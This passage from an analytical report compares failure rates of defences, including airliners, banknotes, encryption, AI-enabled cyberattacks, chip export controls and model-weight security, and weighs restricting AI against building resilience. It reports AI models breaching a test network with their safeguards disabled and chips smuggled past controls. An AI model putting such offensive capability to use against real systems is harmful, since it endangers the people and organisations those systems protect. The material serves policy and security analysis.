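The reinforced cockpit doors and defiant passengers that Schneier credits are plausible causes of the decline in hijackings, partly because they give people less reason to attempt one. Better detection at checkpoints is unlikely to explain the decline, since American screeners still missed most test items in some covert tests.

Neither the airport checkpoint nor the cockpit door stops an attack by a pilot. ABC News' *Pilot attempts to crash plane bound for Tel Aviv* (2026) lists past attacks by crew members, including five since 2013 in which a pilot seems to have tried to crash the plane.

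| Flight | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Mozambique Airlines, 2013 | 33 killed |
| Germanwings, 2015 | 150 killed |
| China Eastern, 2022 | 132 killed |
| Horizon Air, 2023 | Landed safely |
| Flydubai, 2026 | Landed safely |

Three of the five attempts succeeded, a miss rate of 60%. The list isn't complete, and Chinese investigators haven't published their final report on the 2022 crash. Still, the list suggests that planes are safe from their pilots mainly because hardly any pilot wants to crash one. The hijacking count also leaves out some of the worst attacks, since it includes no hijackings for 2015 or 2022.

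The Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit, so a door meant to stop hijackers protected the attacker. On a Flydubai flight, one pilot stabbed the other, who fought back, and the plane dropped thousands of feet in two minutes. Passengers and crew then rushed into the cockpit and regained control, according to *‘I was sure I was going to die’* (McCluskey and Shalev, 2026).

### Counterfeit euro notes

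About 444,000 counterfeit euro notes were withdrawn from circulation in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That rate, 0.0014%, looks better than the yardstick, but it is measured against genuine notes rather than counterfeiting attempts, and it omits fakes that nobody has noticed.

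A counterfeiter cares about the chance that a shop will accept a fake, which may be quite high. Most of the 444,000 fakes had probably fooled at least one person, or they wouldn't have been in circulation. Yet the European Central Bank says most counterfeits are easy to detect and imitate the security features poorly or not at all. The features seem to work well when people check them, but people often don't. Banks' machines catch many of the fakes later.

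The number of counterfeiting attempts also seems to affect the rate of counterfeit euro notes. The rate was 18 per million in 2024, after an exceptionally low period following the pandemic, according to Eunews' *False euros on the rise* (2025). The note designs did not change in those years, so the rise more likely came from changes in how much people counterfeited or used cash.

Criminals also have more lucrative options. The European Central Bank's breakdown by denomination implies that the fakes found in 2025 had a face value of about €23 million, while payment fraud in the EEA came to €4.2 billion in 2024. Good security features probably help keep counterfeiting small, because a convincing copy is expensive to make. Counterfeiters show some signs of adapting. In Germany, the number of fake €100 notes rose by 61% in the first half of 2026 while the total fell by 4.3%, according to Central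 Banking's *Germany sees surge in €100 fakes amid overall counterfeit decline* (2026).

Banknotes therefore have a fairly strong defence, but one that tolerates many small failures. A missed note typically costs somebody €20 or €50.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The shortest keys in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used method, are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 5 trillion years, on average, to find the right one. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work, with almost no extra computation for the user.

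After 10^27 guesses, an attacker would have about a one in 340 billion chance of having found a 128-bit AES key. No other defence in this report can survive so many attempts. Spies and criminals have strong reasons to try to break AES, and they can do so in private without risking arrest, so its record is good evidence that it is a strong defence.

However, guessing keys is the crudest attack, and a mathematician might find a shortcut that makes most of the guesses unnecessary. This is a particular concern for public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over the internet. Its main older forms, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on calculations that are easy to do but seem very hard to reverse. For example, anyone can multiply two huge prime numbers, but working out the primes from the product is much harder, although nobody has proved that it has to be. Hurst (2026),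 in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that for many schemes we can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but we don't know how hard that problem is.

In 2026, AI began to find such shortcuts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a version of AES that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the standard one. Neither attack affected systems in use. Even against this weaker version, the AES attack required 2^105 pieces of data. In *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, the cryptographer Callas (2026) considered that amount physically out of reach.

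In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. One improved a quantum attack on those standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the standards' security, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

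The December results are more serious because they affect encryption that people rely on now. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some current internet encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

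The public doesn't know which algorithms are affected or how badly. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA was already recommending larger curves and keys before the discovery.

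These results change how we should interpret encryption's record. Attackers could make any number of guesses, but few people could devise a new mathematical attack, so encryption had faced far fewer serious attempts than the number of guesses suggests. AI can make many more of these serious attempts. A new attack can also work against everyone who uses the same algorithm, so a single mathematical weakness can affect a very large number of users.

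One remedy is to encrypt with both an older algorithm and a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. This gives two layers of protection because the algorithms rely on different mathematics. Another remedy is to make algorithms easy to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers this a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027.

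A cryptographic design can fail even when the mathematics behind it is sound. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published designs. In each case the fault was in how the designers had built on a mathematical assumption, not in the assumption itself. One design was a digital version of a sealed envelope, which should commit the sender to a single message, but the sender could open it to reveal any message.

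### Conditions that might explain the good records

Six conditions could plausibly make a defence nearly perfect. Looking only at successes would make all six seem important, so for each condition the table also gives a case that met it and still failed.

| Condition | Where it helps | Where it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Few sites to guard | Nuclear weapons | The break-in at Y-12 |
| A scarce material that attackers can't make | Nuclear weapons | The uranium theft at Luch |
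| A check that is cheap to run and expensive to beat | Encryption, banknotes | The weaknesses found in 2026 |
| The power to stop everything on suspicion | Nuclear weapons | The Minot flight |
| Time between breach and harm | Nuclear weapons, banknotes | The Minot flight |
| Attackers who can't retry cheaply | Airliners | September 11, Germanwings |

Having few sites lets a defender spend heavily on each one, but Y-12 had a $150 million security budget and staff still failed to repair the camera or respond properly to the alarm. When attackers can't make a scarce material, they have to steal it, but that gives little protection against employees who already handle it. The thief at Luch worked there, and the Germanwings co-pilot was likewise authorised to be in the cockpit.

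The power to stop everything is useful only if somebody becomes suspicious. Any of the four groups at Minot could have delayed the missiles, but none of them thought anything was wrong. The disruption from stopping also has to be tolerable. A base can delay a flight of nuclear weapons for a day with little disruption, but a bank that froze every payment after each suspicious one would soon lose its customers.

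Time helps defenders only if they notice the breach. Two minutes were enough on the Flydubai flight because the people on board knew at once that something was wrong. At Minot and Barksdale, nobody noticed for 36 hours, until a crew happened to check. With encryption, time can help the attacker. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and a new algorithm can't protect messages they have already copied.

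Making repeat attempts difficult or risky deters hijackers who want money, but it did not deter the September 11 hijackers, who intended to die and needed to succeed only once.

Of the six conditions, only a large gap between the work needed to check and the work needed to cheat has held up against enormous numbers of attempts. Encryption protects billions of devices, needs no scarce material and lets attackers retry with almost no effort, so the other conditions can't explain its record. But the gap can shrink suddenly if somebody finds a better attack. Attackers can also bypass the check, as thieves do when they type stolen card numbers into websites.

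Many defences also lack this advantage. A bank's computer can test whether a chip card holds the right secret key, and a cashier can test whether a note has the right hologram. In both cases, the genuine article has a known feature to check for. Harmless luggage has no such feature, so an airport screener has to recognise every form a bomb might take.

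## Whether these failure rates apply to AI-enabled attacks

The diffusion argument can use these failure rates as evidence, in four steps:

1. If dangerous AI capabilities spread, many people will attempt attacks.
2. One success could be catastrophic, so defences can miss at most about 0.005% of attempts.
3. Defences against adaptive adversaries usually miss far more than that.
4. Defences against AI-enabled attacks will do no better.

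If all four steps are true, defence can't cope and somebody has to stop the capabilities from spreading. The evidence for the third step is strong, although encryption is an exception and the best spam filters nearly are. The other steps are easier to dispute. The conclusion is too, because opponents would also adapt to controls on who can use AI.

### Whether higher stakes would buy better defence

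Banks let some fraud through because stopping it would cost more than it saves, so their miss rates partly reflect a choice. Failures in computer security partly reflect a similar choice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed. Its head, Richard Horne, says organisations have tolerated software flaws "for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If organisations left these weaknesses in place to save money, they could pay to remove many of them once a missed attack might kill thousands of people.

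However, airport checkpoints guard against mass murder, and screeners still missed 67 of 70 test items in 2015. Cameras at Y-12 were also broken, despite the high stakes there.

How much a defender can gain by being stricter depends on how well the defence distinguishes attackers from everyone else. Suppose a checkpoint gives each traveller a suspicion score, and the scores of attackers and innocent travellers follow bell curves of equal width. If the checkpoint misses half of the attackers and stops 1% of innocent travellers, the two groups' average scores are 2.3 standard deviations apart. To miss only 0.005% of attackers, it would have to stop 94% of innocent travellers. In the earlier spam filter example, the averages were six standard deviations apart, so the filter could reach the same miss rate by blocking 1.8% of genuine email.

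Higher stakes therefore help most when a defender already has good evidence and has been ignoring weak suspicions. Otherwise the defender needs a better detector, and spending more may not produce one, as the TSA found with its baggage screening.

AI-enabled attacks probably include both kinds of case. An organisation can remove a known software flaw by installing a patch, without judging who is an attacker. But a company trying to spot the rare user planning a biological attack, among millions of students and researchers, is in much the same position as the checkpoint.

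### Whether several layers would be enough

Most of the failure rates above describe a single layer, but someone planning a biological attack with AI would have to get past several. These include AI companies' safeguards against misuse and screening by companies that make DNA to order, neither of which is perfectly reliable. Even so, five independent layers that each missed 10% of attempts would together meet the yardstick.

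AI could weaken all the layers at once, because an attacker can ask the same model for help at every stage. If that help doubled the miss rate of each of the five layers, the overall miss rate would rise 32-fold, from 0.001% to 0.032%, and the defence would no longer meet the yardstick.

Layers also protect much less if an attacker can retry them one at a time. Suppose there are three layers, each with a miss rate of 10%. An attacker who has to start again after every failure needs 1,000 attempts on average. One who can keep retrying the layer that stopped them needs an average of ten tries per layer, or 30 in all. Hackers can often do this, but someone the police have arrested can't. Adding layers therefore helps most when defenders notice failed attempts and act on them.

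There may also be far fewer than 1,000 attempts, since few of the people who could already carry out a deadly attack ever try.

### What AI does for attackers

The best evidence on AI and computer attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December these two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

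The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take control of the Windows computers in its research division. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network's measured miss rate against this model was therefore 100%, although with only 12 runs the true rate could be as low as about 78%.

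*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no human or AI defenders to respond to an attack. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines.

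Other features of the test may have made the attack harder than a real one. Zero Energy had no staff to trick and none of the old software that accumulates in real companies. AISI also thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

The lack of defenders in the test is probably the most important caveat. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, long enough for a 15-hour attack. But that figure leaves out intruders whom defenders stopped immediately, and an AI model may be easier to notice than a careful human. The test is good evidence that AI can defeat a well-built network that nobody is watching, but weak evidence about networks with alert defenders.

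Some targets are still too hard for AI models. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any of the "elite" ones.

Criminals are already using AI to attack more often. In September 2026, attacks had not yet risen as much as software patches, which were being issued at a record rate, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper rather than creating new kinds.

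### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws first. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which AI agents found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The agents confirmed the flaws and wrote patches for them. The work cost $1.2 million in total, or about $1,280 per flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

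Linux's maintainers seem able to keep up with discoveries on this scale. Horne said in November that they had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

Fixes have come much more slowly in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before similar models spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

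After five months, developers had fixed 202 of the project's findings, or 0.8%, according to the security company VulnCheck. Only 9.8% had reached the people who maintain the software. After seven months, the number fixed was 217, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck worked from Anthropic's own ledger, which may leave out flaws that the partners fixed in their own products, but missing records are unlikely to explain such a large gap between finding and fixing.

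AI-written patches may not close that gap soon. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six complex flaws under various conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. This is only weak evidence about routine patches or newer models, because the researchers chose just six flaws, all difficult.

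AI may also help attackers more than defenders for a more lasting reason. Dave Chismon of the NCSC points out that an attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether an attack worked, whereas success in defence is harder to measure. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A human therefore has to approve many defensive changes, which slows them down.

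Defenders have a big advantage if they search first with a better model than the attacker has, because the flaws they miss should be unusually hard for the attacker to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers fix 950. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining 50, the chance of finding none is only 0.5%. If the remaining flaws are harder to find and the attacker's chance is 0.1% for each, the chance of finding none rises to 95%.

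That protection lasts only until attackers get a better model. OpenAI found that stronger models discover more flaws, so developers would have to search again with each new generation of models and install the fixes before attackers could use those models.

### Whether central control would be more reliable

The case for governments keeping dangerous AI from spreading depends partly on how often their controls would fail. The closest thing to a test is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022.

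Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the known allegations of smuggling, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put anywhere from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

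Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 chips is close to the 140,000 estimated by the think tank CNAS (2025), but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

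These figures don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. The share that got through would be 22% if China would have bought another 3 million H100-equivalents, and 66% if it would have bought only another million. Either way, the controls probably kept some chips out but fell far short of the yardstick.

The smugglers also adapted. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that in the largest case, which prosecutors value at $2.5 billion, employees of the server maker Super Micro allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. A state that fills plutonium cans with another material deceives nuclear inspectors in the same way.

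How much the leaks matter depends on what the controls are for. Training the most powerful models can take hundreds of thousands of chips, so controls that let many through can still slow a rival country down. But a small group might need only eight chips to run a model someone else has trained. The estimated 660,000 leaked chips would be enough for more than 80,000 such groups.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to control. Companies can keep them at a few well-guarded sites, as governments do with nuclear weapons. But a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and nobody can recall copies that have spread. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to make weights safe from the most capable states. They think the attempt could take years and drive away foreign researchers, so they would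 aim instead to stop terrorists and employees who leak weights on principle.

There is no public failure rate for the security that protects AI model weights. Suppose five companies hold dangerous weights and each has an independent 5% chance per year of losing them. The chance of at least one leak within three years is 54%. Each company would have to cut its annual risk to about 0.3% to bring that chance down to 5%. Security also doesn't help if a developer chooses to publish its weights.

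### The case for using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that present defences can't reliably stop them. But Toner thinks long-term restrictions on AI would fail and threaten freedom. The first model to reach a given level of ability may need a huge computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, and within a couple of years a powerful home computer may be enough.

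Toner compares this to a world in which building a bomb took less and less uranium. At first, governments could monitor large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner would instead treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies would use it to help power and water utilities improve their security, build new defensive software, and plan for recovery from major cyberattacks. They could also prepare for biological attacks by developing vaccines that work on many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. Toner would also accept limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for months or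 years.

This approach has two strengths that restrictions lack. Many of the measures would also help against natural pandemics and ordinary hackers, so they would be useful even if no AI-enabled catastrophe came. The measures would also keep working after a dangerous model leaked.

However, the buffer may be too short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models of 2026 matched the hacking abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. According to the NCSC, criminals can also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, so some may not have to wait for open models to catch up.

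A few months seems long enough to patch Linux but not a power grid that has to keep running. It is much too short to develop a new vaccine and build the factories to make it. Toner concedes that the plan could fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together, but still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than restricting access.

### The case for restricting access

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that some defences can't keep up with attacks, however hard people work on them. A virus can spread around the world before anyone develops a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Power grids and water plants often can't patch their software quickly. Giving everyone the same AI wouldn't make attackers and defenders equal in these cases, because defenders would still be slower to respond.

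They also point to the precedent of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments have long restricted the ingredients of these weapons, and catastrophes with them have been rare. Even enemies have cooperated on this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

Their plan has three layers. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, inspect data centres, and require chips that can report their location and switch themselves off. Companies would protect their models' weights and vet their staff. They would also build safeguards into the models, and countries would agree not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

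Hendrycks and colleagues expect the chip features to reduce smuggling, but not to work perfectly. They can also argue that early restriction is the more cautious choice, because a government can later relax an unnecessary restriction but can't take back a model that millions of people have downloaded.

But their plan needs every country that can train a dangerous model to cooperate, including some whose companies now publish model weights. As Toner argues, the number of such countries will grow as training gets cheaper. The nuclear precedent may also be misleading, since enriching uranium hasn't become easier nearly as fast.

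### What each approach assumes about reliability

Restrictions mainly reduce the number of attempts, while resilience can also limit the harm from attacks that succeed. The table shows how each would change the highest miss rate a defence could have while still offering a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The 99% figures are invented.

| Approach | Attempts | Successes that become catastrophes | Highest tolerable miss rate |
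|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | All | 0.005% |
| Restrictions prevent 99% of attempts | 10 | All | 0.5% |
| Resilience contains 99% of successes | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Both | 10 | 1% | 51% |

With both in place, a defence could be as unreliable as the guards at federal buildings, who miss about half of test items. With only one, the defence's miss rate would have to be 0.5%, far below that of any American checkpoint with public test results.

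Toner's approach therefore depends on society being able to contain nearly all successful attacks, and learning to do so before the capability spreads. That seems achievable for many cyberattacks, where a company can restore its systems from backups. It is much more doubtful for a contagious virus, because containing 99% of releases would require vaccines, equipment and monitoring that work against diseases nobody has seen before.

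Hendrycks and colleagues have to assume that restrictions can keep nearly all would-be attackers from getting the capability while it remains dangerous. The chip smuggling figures make that doubtful for hardware, though a terrorist group has far less money and expertise than the buyers in China. The restrictions could also fail all at once. If one leak of model weights restored the number of attempts to 1,000, a defence with a 51% miss rate would have a 0.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if resilience measures still contained 99% of the attacks that got through.
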